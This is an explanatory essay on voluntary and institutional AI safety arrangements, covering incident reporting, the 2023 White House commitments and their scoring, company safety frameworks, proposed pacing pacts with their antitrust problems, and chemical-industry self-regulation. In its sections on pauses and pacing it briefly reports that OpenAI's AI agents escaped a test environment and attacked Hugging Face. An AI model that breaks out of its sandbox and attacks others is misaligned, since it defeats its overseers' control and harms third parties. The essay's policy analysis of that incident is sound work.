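# Voluntary Efforts and Institutional Solutions in AI Safety: Pledges, Red-Teaming Events, Incident Databases and the Case for Binding Oversight

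## What voluntary and institutional safety arrangements have to do

AI safety arrangements are the practices, agreements, organizations and laws through which people try to learn how AI systems fail and prevent the same failures from recurring. Companies, researchers and nonprofits take part in some of these arrangements voluntarily, while others are based on law. Until recently, almost all of this work was voluntary. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists only China and the European Union as having adopted rules by July 2025 that require companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that handle many different tasks. California has since passed its own law. It is still unclear how much voluntary work can achieve, and what a body with legal powers would need in order to do better.

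The debate centers on four voluntary efforts. The AI Incident Database is a public, searchable record of harms involving AI. The researcher Sean McGregor began it in 2018 with help from the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of companies and civil-society groups. The research nonprofit MITRE (2026) maintains ATLAS, a catalog of the methods attackers use against AI systems and the defenses against them. At DEF CON, a yearly hacker convention in Las Vegas, volunteers try in public to make AI models misbehave. AI companies have also made safety pledges, the best known being eight commitments to the White House in 2023. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies against those commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

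### One failure and five tasks

Suppose a company sells a health chatbot that runs on another firm's language model. A father asks it how much of a liquid painkiller to give his feverish two-year-old. Pharmacies sell the medicine in two strengths. The chatbot gives the right volume for the weaker one, but the father has the stronger one, and the child goes to hospital with an overdose. Another parent gets the same answer but checks the label and gives the correct dose.

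The case is invented but plausible. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association in the United States took down a chatbot called Tessa, which had reportedly given advice that could harm the people it was meant to help. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) lists the incident among thirteen that volunteers submitted to the AI Incident Database over two months.

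The child's case is an AI incident, an event in which an AI system plays a part in harm. The mother's is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. Wei and Heim count near misses as incidents, while the OECD note *Name it to tame it* uses "incident" only for actual harm and calls a potentially harmful event a "hazard". Both events involved the same flaw, which is that the chatbot names a dose without asking about the strength. That flaw exists whether or not anyone has been harmed yet.

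Before any of this makes the next child safer, people have to notice the failure, report it, investigate its cause, set a standard, and make companies comply.

Incidents are hard to notice. The hospital doctor sees an overdose and may never hear of the chatbot. The chatbot company has a record of the conversation, but it looks like a polite answer to an ordinary question. The mother's near miss leaves even less trace, which is unfortunate because near misses are common. Wei and Heim cite an estimate from health care that they occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events.

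People can also look for flaws in advance by red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) breaks the usual practice into four steps: gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system, have them draw out bad behavior, and analyze the results to reduce that behavior and test later models. According to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), the aim is coverage, a view of all the ways a system could do harm, but the field has no coherent theory of how to achieve it. A red team of pharmacists would surely try some dosage questions, but whether they would try this medicine at this strength is partly luck. Axios' *AI security needs a rework, hacker group says* (2025) reported that organizers of the DEF CON events have called one-off exercises insufficient for this reason and want a standing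 system for tracking flaws.

Next, someone who has noticed the failure must report it to someone who can act. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a product problem told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% and a government agency 10%. So the father's complaint will probably reach the chatbot company and may well go no further, even if the fault lies in the underlying model and a dozen other products share it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu et al., 2026) compares 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Their forms had from 7 to 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Eight coordinated with other organizations in some way, but recipients do not by default forward a report to everyone affected, so the person who found the flaw has to do it.

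An incident report can show that something went wrong without showing why. The model may have learned from an outdated leaflet, the chatbot company may have instructed it to keep answers short and skip follow-up questions, or an update the week before may have broken something. Each cause needs a different fix, and telling them apart requires the exact model version, how the user accessed it, and the logs. Companies hold nearly all of this information. Longpre and colleagues found that most reporting systems record only the model's name or leave the rest to free text. Wei and Heim consider AI incident investigation immature and are unsure whether independent databases can prompt such investigations inside companies or agencies. Dixon and Frase propose an independent agency to investigate significant incidents, modeled on the boards that look for the root causes of transport accidents.

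A standard turns one company's fix into a rule for all companies. For example, it could require a health chatbot to ask about a medicine's strength before naming a dose, and require its maker to test for this before release. The wording of a standard matters a great deal. Wei and Heim describe American state laws that required companies to disclose data breaches but exempted encrypted data. Companies then did not disclose breaches in which the thief had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

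The remaining problem is compliance, since a rival may read the new standard, decide that follow-up questions annoy customers, and carry on as before. Somebody has to check whether companies comply and be able to act if they don't. Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021) argue in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* that outside audits create trust only if failing one has meaningful consequences. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can recall a medical device or withdraw its authorization, but nobody has comparable power over a company merely because it has broken a voluntary pledge.

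Any safety arrangement can be judged by these five tasks, though few attempt all of them. For example, a database may be excellent at collecting reports but unable to make anyone comply, and a regulator that can impose heavy fines may never learn of the failures it could punish.

### Voluntary, mandatory and hybrid arrangements

An arrangement is voluntary if nobody faces a legal penalty for staying out of it or for breaking a promise made under it. It is mandatory if the law requires certain organizations to act. Dixon and Frase also distinguish citizen reporting, in which members of the public, journalists and watchdog groups submit what they know. The existing AI incident databases mostly work this way. A hybrid arrangement combines a legal duty for some parties or events with voluntary participation for the rest. For example, the chatbot company would have to report the child's overdose,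 and the mother could choose to report her near miss.

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, a study requested by the state's governor, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) favor a hybrid reporting system for AI, such as one that requires reports from developers and lets users report voluntarily, because mandatory and voluntary reporting capture different information. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that device manufacturers acting under a legal duty file 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the FDA's central database. Near misses mostly come in through voluntary channels. A legal duty doesn't guarantee reporting, and Bommasani and colleagues point to evidence of low compliance with mandatory reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines.

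Another reason to run more than one channel is that reporting can serve two purposes. It can help others learn from a mistake, or it can hold whoever caused the harm accountable. Wei and Heim found that few systems do both, because the two goals require conflicting designs. For example, an engineer will describe a mistake more frankly to a body that cannot fine her employer.

### What makes an institution

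An institutional solution is a standing body or legal duty with its own authority, staff and funding, which does not depend on the consent of those it oversees. Government sponsorship alone does not produce one. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute is a state body that tests advanced models, but it rests on no statute and cannot compel a company to hand over a model, change it or hold it back. For that reason, Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rates the institute's power to correct or halt an AI system as "failing". Similarly, if the chatbot company refused to release its logs, an investigator without legal authority could not force it to.

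Oversight bodies need money and staff to use their authority. Dixon and Frase describe the AI incident databases as dependent on volunteers and private donations. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that administering and reviewing compulsory reports of cyber incidents would cost the US cybersecurity agency billions of dollars over ten years, though they think the benefits probably far exceed the cost. A body can also lose staff while keeping its powers. Rost notes that the FDA lost about 15% of its workforce while device submissions were rising.

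Safety oversight has to be independent, first of all from the companies. Rost observes that under the voluntary commitments, AI developers define safety, test themselves against their own definition and interpret the results. But a regulator may also have its own reasons to ignore problems. Wei and Heim mention agencies that avoid soliciting reports because they fear the numbers will reflect badly on them.

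Safety arrangements need continuity. The UK institute's mandate shifted twice in its first 15 months. The Federation of American Scientists, arguing for a federal reporting hub, says the incident databases last only as long as their host organizations support them, whereas a statute would guarantee the hub's existence. That guarantee would be limited, since a legislature can repeal the statute or cut the hub's funding.

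### Why companies keep failures to themselves

Companies are best placed to provide information about AI failures, but they have good reasons not to share it. Avin and colleagues call this a classic collective action problem. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, define the term in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) as a situation in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each party believes that not cooperating is in its own interest.

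Suppose, to use invented figures, that publishing a failure loses a company 2 units through lawsuits and bad headlines, and saves its only rival 5, because the rival can fix the same flaw before it hurts anyone. If both publish, each gains 3, and if neither does, each stays at 0. If only one publishes, it loses 2 and its rival gains 5. Each company therefore does better by 2 if it stays silent, whatever the other does, so if both reason this way, they end up at 0 when they could both have gained 3.

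Documenting a failure exposes a company to real legal risk. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, explains that a plaintiff's lawyer would want a frank internal account of what went wrong, and that courts can order the company to produce it. The companies that understand a failure best are therefore the most reluctant to write it down. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested safe harbors, which are promises that people who report in good faith will not suffer for it.

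Companies' public disclosures loosely fit this picture. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) matched AI incidents with corporate filings and found that the share of companies disclosing any AI harm rose from 13% at the end of 2022 to 57% in the third quarter of 2026. Yet companies rarely began to disclose a type of risk after an incident of their own. Their disclosures seem to follow the general conversation about AI more than the companies' own experience. A filing that names a type of risk also gives much less information than an account of a particular failure would.

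Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make cooperation more likely: trust between the companies, large shared gains, small losses for a company that cooperates when others don't, small gains for those that don't cooperate, and a large shared loss if none do. Anonymous disclosure to a trusted third party, which Avin and colleagues propose, would reduce a company's losses from being candid. Companies may already face a shared loss. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, McGregor warns that without good government statistics the public will blame even the most responsible company for harm that the least responsible one causes.

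Law can change these payoffs directly by fining companies that conceal failures. In the example, the expected fine has to exceed the 2 that a company saves by saying nothing, so if regulators discover only one concealed failure in ten, the fine itself must exceed 20. A reporting duty therefore depends on someone being able to detect failures independently, and a weak regulator's mandate may change little.

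### Three views of voluntary action

Those who think voluntary action is enough for now can point to its results. Rost, a severe critic of the company commitments, grants that the leading AI laboratories have invested more in safety infrastructure than any law required. Regulation can also go wrong. Askell and colleagues note that it would require regulators to have detailed technical understanding, that companies can move to another country, and that badly designed rules can discourage innovation and even increase the risk to the public. A rule on what chatbots may say about drug doses, for example, is harder to write before an overdose than after one, especially when the technology changes every few months.

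Others see voluntary work as a first step toward law. Avin and colleagues expected that incident sharing might become a legal requirement and offered voluntary schemes to use in the meantime. There is some evidence that such early work gets used. According to McGregor, the OECD built its common framework for incident reporting on foundations that the AI Incident Database helped to lay. He still calls the database's achievements "far from enough" and advises governments to begin with security incidents, where agreement is broad, and to widen the scope once they have the capacity.

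Critics suspect that voluntary programs take the place of law and delay it. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested this in experiments in which voters, activists and government officials learned of companies' voluntary environmental programs. Fairly modest programs made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a theoretical economics study, finds that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays. Neither work concerns AI, and a law may still pass when demand for it falls. But Malhotra and colleagues found the effect strongest when every company in an industry had joined, and universal participation is also needed to solve the collective action problem. A voluntary program that every company joins may therefore do the most to weaken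 demand for stricter rules.

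## Company pledges: the White House commitments of 2023 and their successors

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the White House that they would test their most powerful AI models before release, guard them against theft and tell the public about the models' limits. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple signed in July 2024, after launching its own AI product. These were the first major commitments leading AI companies had made to governments.

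The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* is a three-page list of eight promises, with no penalties and no procedure for checking compliance. Promises about particular models cover only those more powerful overall than the best model the company has already made. The July version instead applied only to models that surpassed everything then on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-4. Suppose the dosing error in the health chatbot example came from a routine update that left the underlying model no more powerful than before. The promise to red-team new models would not have applied, even if the model's developer had signed.

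The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. The text does not specify who decides when that has happened, or whether a state law would be enough. This omission hardly mattered in 2023, but several states now regulate frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The next administration rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI but did not undo the commitments.

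### Sixteen companies, thirty questions

Wang and colleagues examined whether the companies had done what they promised. This was difficult because the commitments never specify how much of anything is enough. The researchers therefore split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on an excerpt from the text, and applied them to all 16 companies. A company earned a point if its own publications, up to December 31, 2024, contained enough evidence that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, press reports and outside analyses did not count. Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 363, about three-quarters. The whole team settled the rest.

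| Commitment | What the companies promised | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Test new models with internal and outside teams, for risks ranging from weapons to bias | 3 | 35% |
| Information sharing | Work toward sharing news of dangerous capabilities and evaded safeguards with governments and other companies | 4 | 53% |
| Securing model weights | Protect unreleased weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, from theft and leaks | 3 | 17% |
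| Outside reporting | Reward people who find and report weaknesses | 2 | 34% |
| Marking AI content | Help users recognize AI-generated sound and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | Publish what each new model can do, where it fails and how it did in safety tests | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | Study harms such as bias, protect privacy and children, and empower safety teams | 4 | 55% |
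| Society's greatest challenges | Support AI work on problems such as climate change and cancer, and educate workers and citizens | 3 | 35% |

OpenAI came first with 25 of 30 points, or 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple came last with four points, or 13%. The journal's abstract gives the average score as 52%, while the paper's results section gives 53.3%. The discrepancy is larger for weight security, where the average is 17% in some places and 22.9% in others, because Palantir's score is inconsistent. The text lists Palantir among 11 companies that scored zero, but a table in the longer version credits it with all three points. Moving one company out of 16 from zero to full marks raises the average by about six percentage points, so the 17% average is the one consistent with the 11 zeros.

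The six highest scores went to the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of advanced AI. They averaged 74%, against 41% for the other companies. Companies did best on disclosures that also help sell their products. For example, all 16 described what their models could do. Only OpenAI and Anthropic shared non-public information with the government, by giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

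### How a red-teaming score comes about

The three indicators for the red-teaming commitment are whether a company's own staff red-team its models, whether outsiders do, and whether the testing covers all the risks that the commitment names. Those risks are biological, chemical and radiological weapons; hacking; the use of tools and control of physical systems; models that copy themselves; and societal harms such as discrimination.

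Adobe scored 0% on red-teaming. It had tested its image generator Firefly internally, but the scorers gave it no point because they could not tell which risks it had tested for. It paid outside researchers for finding bugs, but the scorers did not consider this an organized red-teaming effort, and they found nothing on coverage. Amazon scored 33%. It got the point for internal testing because its staff tested its models by hand, but the scorers found no evidence of outside red-teaming. It did not get the point for coverage because it had published nothing about self-copying or tool use. Anthropic scored 100%. It described its internal tests, had worked with outside biosecurity experts and had taken part in a public red-teaming event, and the scorers accepted its coverage.

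Across all companies, seven earned the first point, eight the second and two the third. That makes 17 of a possible 48, or 35%.

Amazon's red-teaming score may be too low. In explaining a different indicator, on publishing test results, Wang and colleagues write that Amazon reports using external red teams but not what they found. By that account, Amazon also deserved the second point, which would double its red-teaming score to 67% but raise its overall score only from 67% to 70%. A company's score on a single commitment rests on two to seven judgments, so changing one can shift that score a lot, but it affects the overall ranking less.

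A yes is also weak evidence that the work was done well. A company that spent a weekend on internal red-teaming could earn the same point as one that spent three months on it and delayed a release because of the results.

### Silence, late signers and easy points

A zero means that the scorers found no adequate public evidence. But apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish any. They have a decent excuse for withholding details of how they protect model weights, because those details could help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that at least one company met each of the three security indicators, so some disclosure must be possible. The 17% is best read as a measure of what companies revealed about their security. Their actual security may be much better or much worse.

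Eight companies scored zero on outside reporting. The excuse does not work here, because a reward for finding flaws attracts reports only if people know about it.

Companies also had different amounts of time to act on the commitments. Apple signed only five months before the cutoff. But the September 2023 group had more than 15 months and still averaged 45%, against 69% for the companies that signed two months earlier. The extra two months can hardly explain that gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fit the commitments better. If so, part of what the study measured would have happened without any pledge. Nobody recorded what the companies were doing before they signed, so the scores cannot measure the pledge's effect.

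Other features of the method make companies look better than they are. Eight companies produced no audio or image models but still received full credit for marking AI content. Anthropic earned four of its 24 points this way. Without the commitment on marking content, the average over the remaining 26 indicators drops to about 47%. Every company got a point for belonging to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, whether or not it shared anything there. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

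The study shows that an outsider who reads hundreds of company documents still cannot find out whether companies kept their promises. Some may have kept promises quietly, and others earned points for very little, so the results do not mean that companies kept half their promises. The companies' own progress reports did not solve the problem either. Meta counted publishing material about its models as information sharing, and Salesforce cited a bug bounty program without specifying that it covered AI systems. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges define what counts as fulfillment, assign each promise to the companies it fits, and require public proof, for example in a report six months after signing.

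### From Seoul to the companies' own frameworks

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Nine of them had already signed the White House commitments. The newcomers included xAI in the United States, Mistral in France, Samsung and Naver in South Korea, and Zhipu in China. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #36*, the signatories promised to assess the risks of their models at every stage, to define in advance which risks would be intolerable, to keep risks below those thresholds, and potentially to halt development or deployment if they could not. The eight White House commitments included no comparable promise, so a company could find a serious risk through red-teaming and still release the model without breaking any of them.

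Companies put the Seoul promises into practice through written safety frameworks, which follow an if-then pattern. For example, a company might promise that if a model can seriously help someone build a biological weapon, it will not release the model without stronger safeguards. Anthropic had already adopted one, its Responsible Scaling Policy. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* describes a rush of new frameworks around the Paris summit of February 2025, from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates. Google DeepMind updated its existing framework.

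Promises to stop development have fared worse. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, grades nine leading AI companies in its AI Safety Index. In July 2026, KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported the index's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain red lines. "Weakened or abandoned" is a broad category, since rewording a threshold is less serious than deleting it. Still, all four companies were among the six best scorers on the White House commitments, so a good disclosure record in 2024 evidently did not guarantee that a company would keep its promise to pause, the most expensive one it had made.

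Google had also dropped an older pledge. In 2018, after employees protested its work for the Pentagon, it announced that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. According to Wildeford, the company removed this commitment in early 2025, citing competition and geopolitics. He says the change may have been justified, but that companies often make bold ethical commitments under public scrutiny and quietly retreat from them later.

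Companies have also slowed down without a pledge that clearly obliged them to. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* recounts that OpenAI paused work on its next model, Astra, after OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI had unveiled the model by early September. In November Anthropic announced that it had postponed the start of its next model's main training run from that month to January. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that no security incident had prompted the delay. The company wanted time to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably a model behaves as its makers intend. It is also trying out a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model in research to make the next one more capable.

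Anthropic will wait longer if its safeguards still fall short in January, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), and small-scale research has continued in the meantime. Six weeks is a real sacrifice in such a fast-moving industry, but Anthropic chose the length of the delay and will judge for itself whether the safeguards suffice. Amodei also wrote that the company would stop altogether if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely, as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Outsiders cannot hold a company to a promise that depends on what its leaders believe, as they could, at least in principle, with a published red line.

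### Are pledges worth having?

Defenders of pledges first argue that pledges can be adopted quickly. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues that mature risk management could take decades of research, and shares Askell and colleagues' worry about badly designed rules. He wants companies to release their safety frameworks in rough form, try them out and keep improving them, as they would early versions of a product. On this view, critics should focus less on missing rigor and more on how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the open questions.

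A company can also weaken its framework when revising it, so someone has to check the direction of the changes as well as their frequency. Wildeford, who is sympathetic to pledges, raises a more serious problem with learning by trial and error. Pennsylvania passed its first dam safety law after a dam there collapsed in 1911 and killed 78 people, but a sufficiently bad AI failure might leave nobody able to pass such a law. This objection is strongest for catastrophic risks. For errors such as a wrong drug dose, it is sensible to try a safeguard and improve it.

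The Center for AI Safety considers the promises AI companies made in Seoul useful as one layer of defense but insufficient, because companies can break them without serious consequences and have a profit motive to do so. It cites Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two former OpenAI board members, who concluded from their time on the board that AI companies cannot be trusted to govern themselves.

A reader with experience of voluntary commitments in other industries commented on the newsletter that this was too simple. A company that abandons a pledge looks hypocritical to its staff, its regulators and the public. If it used the pledge in advertising, it may face claims of deception, and if it is publicly traded, investors may sue it for misleading them. Large organizations also find it hard to dismantle established teams and procedures. The risk of investor lawsuits has become more relevant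 since Anthropic went public in November 2026.

A company that breaks its promise can face embarrassment or a lawsuit, but only if someone can show that it did. The White House signatories agreed to "commit generally to" protecting children, and it is hard to imagine what would breach that. Numerical thresholds and promises to pause are far easier to enforce, but they are also the promises companies have the most reason to soften. Four leading companies weakened their promises to pause, evidently judging that they could tolerate any harm to their reputations.

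Pledges may also lead to laws. Wildeford points to aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices through industry associations long before regulators made them compulsory. Lawmakers who can see that a practice works are less likely to write a rule that backfires. Courts can use pledges even without a new statute. When they decide whether a company was negligent, they often look at what similar companies do, so a safeguard that most of the industry has adopted can become the standard for the rest. If the leading health chatbots all asked about a medicine's strength before naming a dose, the father in the example would have a better case against the maker of one that didn't.

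However, aviation had decades to go through this process, and Wildeford doubts that there will be as much time with AI. Another danger is that voluntary programs reduce the demand for strict rules, as Malhotra and colleagues found in their experiments. AI pledges have not prevented legislation, since state laws have made some of them binding. The chemical and nuclear industries have a longer record on this question.

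Amodei defends voluntary action as a "race to the top", in which a company adopts a good practice and pushes its rivals to follow. He says that when candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but worries that some candidates may name a practice mainly to please Anthropic. His larger objection is that Anthropic must stay near the front of the AI race to set an example, which speeds up the race in return for safety standards he considers woefully inadequate.

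Amodei no longer thinks voluntary pledges are enough. In June 2025 he argued that companies might need legal incentives to keep disclosing safety information, because their own reasons for doing so could change as models became more powerful, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. A year later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he described political institutions as far too slow for the technology. In the same essay he went beyond transparency and called for compulsory testing by outsiders and an agency that could block dangerous models, as The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports. Critics can point out that strict rules might suit a large company with money to comply, but his shift is still notable because he heads one of the highest-scoring companies.

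### A pact to slow down

In the pledges described so far, each company makes promises only for itself, which leaves the collective action problem unsolved. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July 2026 that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone. The same month, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to deliberately slow automated AI research. One of them, John Schulman, added that he would like the companies to start designing such mechanisms before the government gets involved.

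*Coordinated Pausing* had already proposed a scheme for frontier developers based on tests for dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought AI labs should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

In September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on all frontier laboratories to immediately establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). The companies would negotiate the framework together, and third parties could verify it. Alex Bores of New York, Daniel Didech of Illinois and Scott Wiener of California led the effort, and state senators Andrew Gounardes and Mary Edly-Allen also signed. In *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, Wiener's office linked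 the call to the attack on Hugging Face and to OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the level of hacking ability that the company classes as critical.

The legislators explained that they sought a voluntary agreement because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act, and that they did not regard the pact as a replacement for law. Their proposal addresses two weaknesses of the White House commitments, since it would bind rivals to each other and let outsiders check the result. But it leaves the companies to agree on how much to slow down, what to measure, who would do the checking and what would happen to a company that cheated. The legislators wanted the pact to last until progress on safety had "demonstrably surpassed" the race for capability, but they proposed no way of comparing the two.

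On September 12 Amodei published a plan with some of the same elements. Frontier companies would first give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access to their offices and systems. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same.

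The value of such checks depends on how independent the evaluators are. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. It adds that METR, a nonprofit evaluator that claims to take no money from AI companies, has received funding from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's co-founder, Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. This does not prove that the evaluators would be lenient with Anthropic. But an evaluator with a contract that large has much to lose by displeasing its client, and independent verification requires a body that the company does not control.

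### The antitrust obstacle

A pact among competitors also creates a legal problem, because the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, restricts agreements between competitors that limit trade. Suppose the leading AI companies agreed that each would wait 90 days before using a new model to build its successor. Even if they did so purely for safety, their customers would get better models later, and no company would have to fear that a rival might overtake it in the meantime. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could see such a pact as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, an existing statute on joint research, would protect the companies only in part, so the firm stresses the need to involve the government and perhaps pass a new safe harbor.

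Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver that would let competing laboratories discuss joint limits on the pace of development, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed variations on his plan within hours. But Altman also said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing AI safety.

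The two positions are compatible. A company can improve its security, admit evaluators or delay its own training run without consulting anyone, and a decision it truly makes alone is not an agreement. Amodei was asking for permission to agree with rivals on how fast they would all go. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. The state lawmakers' pact would face the same difficulty, which their statement does not mention. Altman's point is still useful for judging companies' excuses, because most of what they promised in 2023 requires no agreement about speed.

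On September 18 subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Similar public statements fall well short of a signed pact, and the allegation may fail. But the suit came less than a week after Amodei's essay, and a cautious company lawyer will probably advise executives to talk less to their counterparts about safety, at least when it concerns the pace of development.

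The American Conservative defends the suspicion behind such suits. It argues that a slowdown would create a cartel that benefits Anthropic and other established companies, while the accompanying rules would burden newcomers that cannot afford to comply. This is a reasonable concern about any pact that market leaders negotiate among themselves. Restricting only the most capable models would lessen the concern, but newcomers hoping to build such models would still have to follow rules their rivals wrote.

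A statute would avoid the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with one another. It could also bind companies that refused to join a pact. Amodei made this point in September when he called regulation of all US frontier companies the most effective method of pacing, because it covers "even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily".

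## Self-regulation in the chemical and nuclear industries

The chemical and nuclear industries have both tried to regulate themselves without waiting for a statute. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and American chemical companies later adopted a joint safety program called Responsible Care. American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, the year a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Both programs have run long enough for researchers to study what companies did after promising to improve safety.

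### Responsible Care

The Bhopal disaster damaged the reputation of chemical companies that had nothing to do with it. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) cites polls in which favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another. The industry's main US trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, responded in 1989 by making Responsible Care a condition of membership.

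The program's six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but they prescribed activities and left the results to each company. For example, the pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying an amount. A company could comply by redesigning its production or by starting a program to use less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

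Outsiders had trouble checking on members. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, recount that in 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, an advocacy organization, phoned 192 participating facilities with nine questions about policies that the program required them to make public. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those, or about 19 facilities, answered every question.

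### Did members pollute less?

US law requires chemical plants to report their toxic emissions, so researchers could measure what members did as well as what they published. Nobody could do that for the AI companies that signed the White House commitments.

King and Lenox followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of the companies took part in Responsible Care, and the rest were the comparison group. The researchers weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They predicted each facility's emissions from its size and line of business, and compared the prediction with what the facility emitted.

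Members polluted more than expected for their size and line of business, and afterwards they improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant, but this test had little data because it depends on companies that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about claiming that the program made its members worse, and more confident that it did not make them improve faster. They also acknowledge that members may simply have reported their emissions more carefully.

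The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. After 1990, non-members began cutting faster while members continued at their old pace, perhaps because the program led activists and regulators to focus on the companies outside it.

Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, names three problems with self-regulation programs. Adverse selection means a program attracts the companies with the most to hide. If outsiders can't tell members apart, a dirty company gets the same good name as a clean one and needs it more. Moral hazard means a company can reduce its efforts after joining, because the good name protects it from pressure. Free riding means enjoying a benefit that others pay for. A company that installs an expensive filter bears the whole cost, while every chemical company shares the improved reputation. Jennifer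 Nash points out in a study of industry codes that companies enjoy many of the benefits of a trade association's lobbying without joining, so they can free ride from outside a program too.

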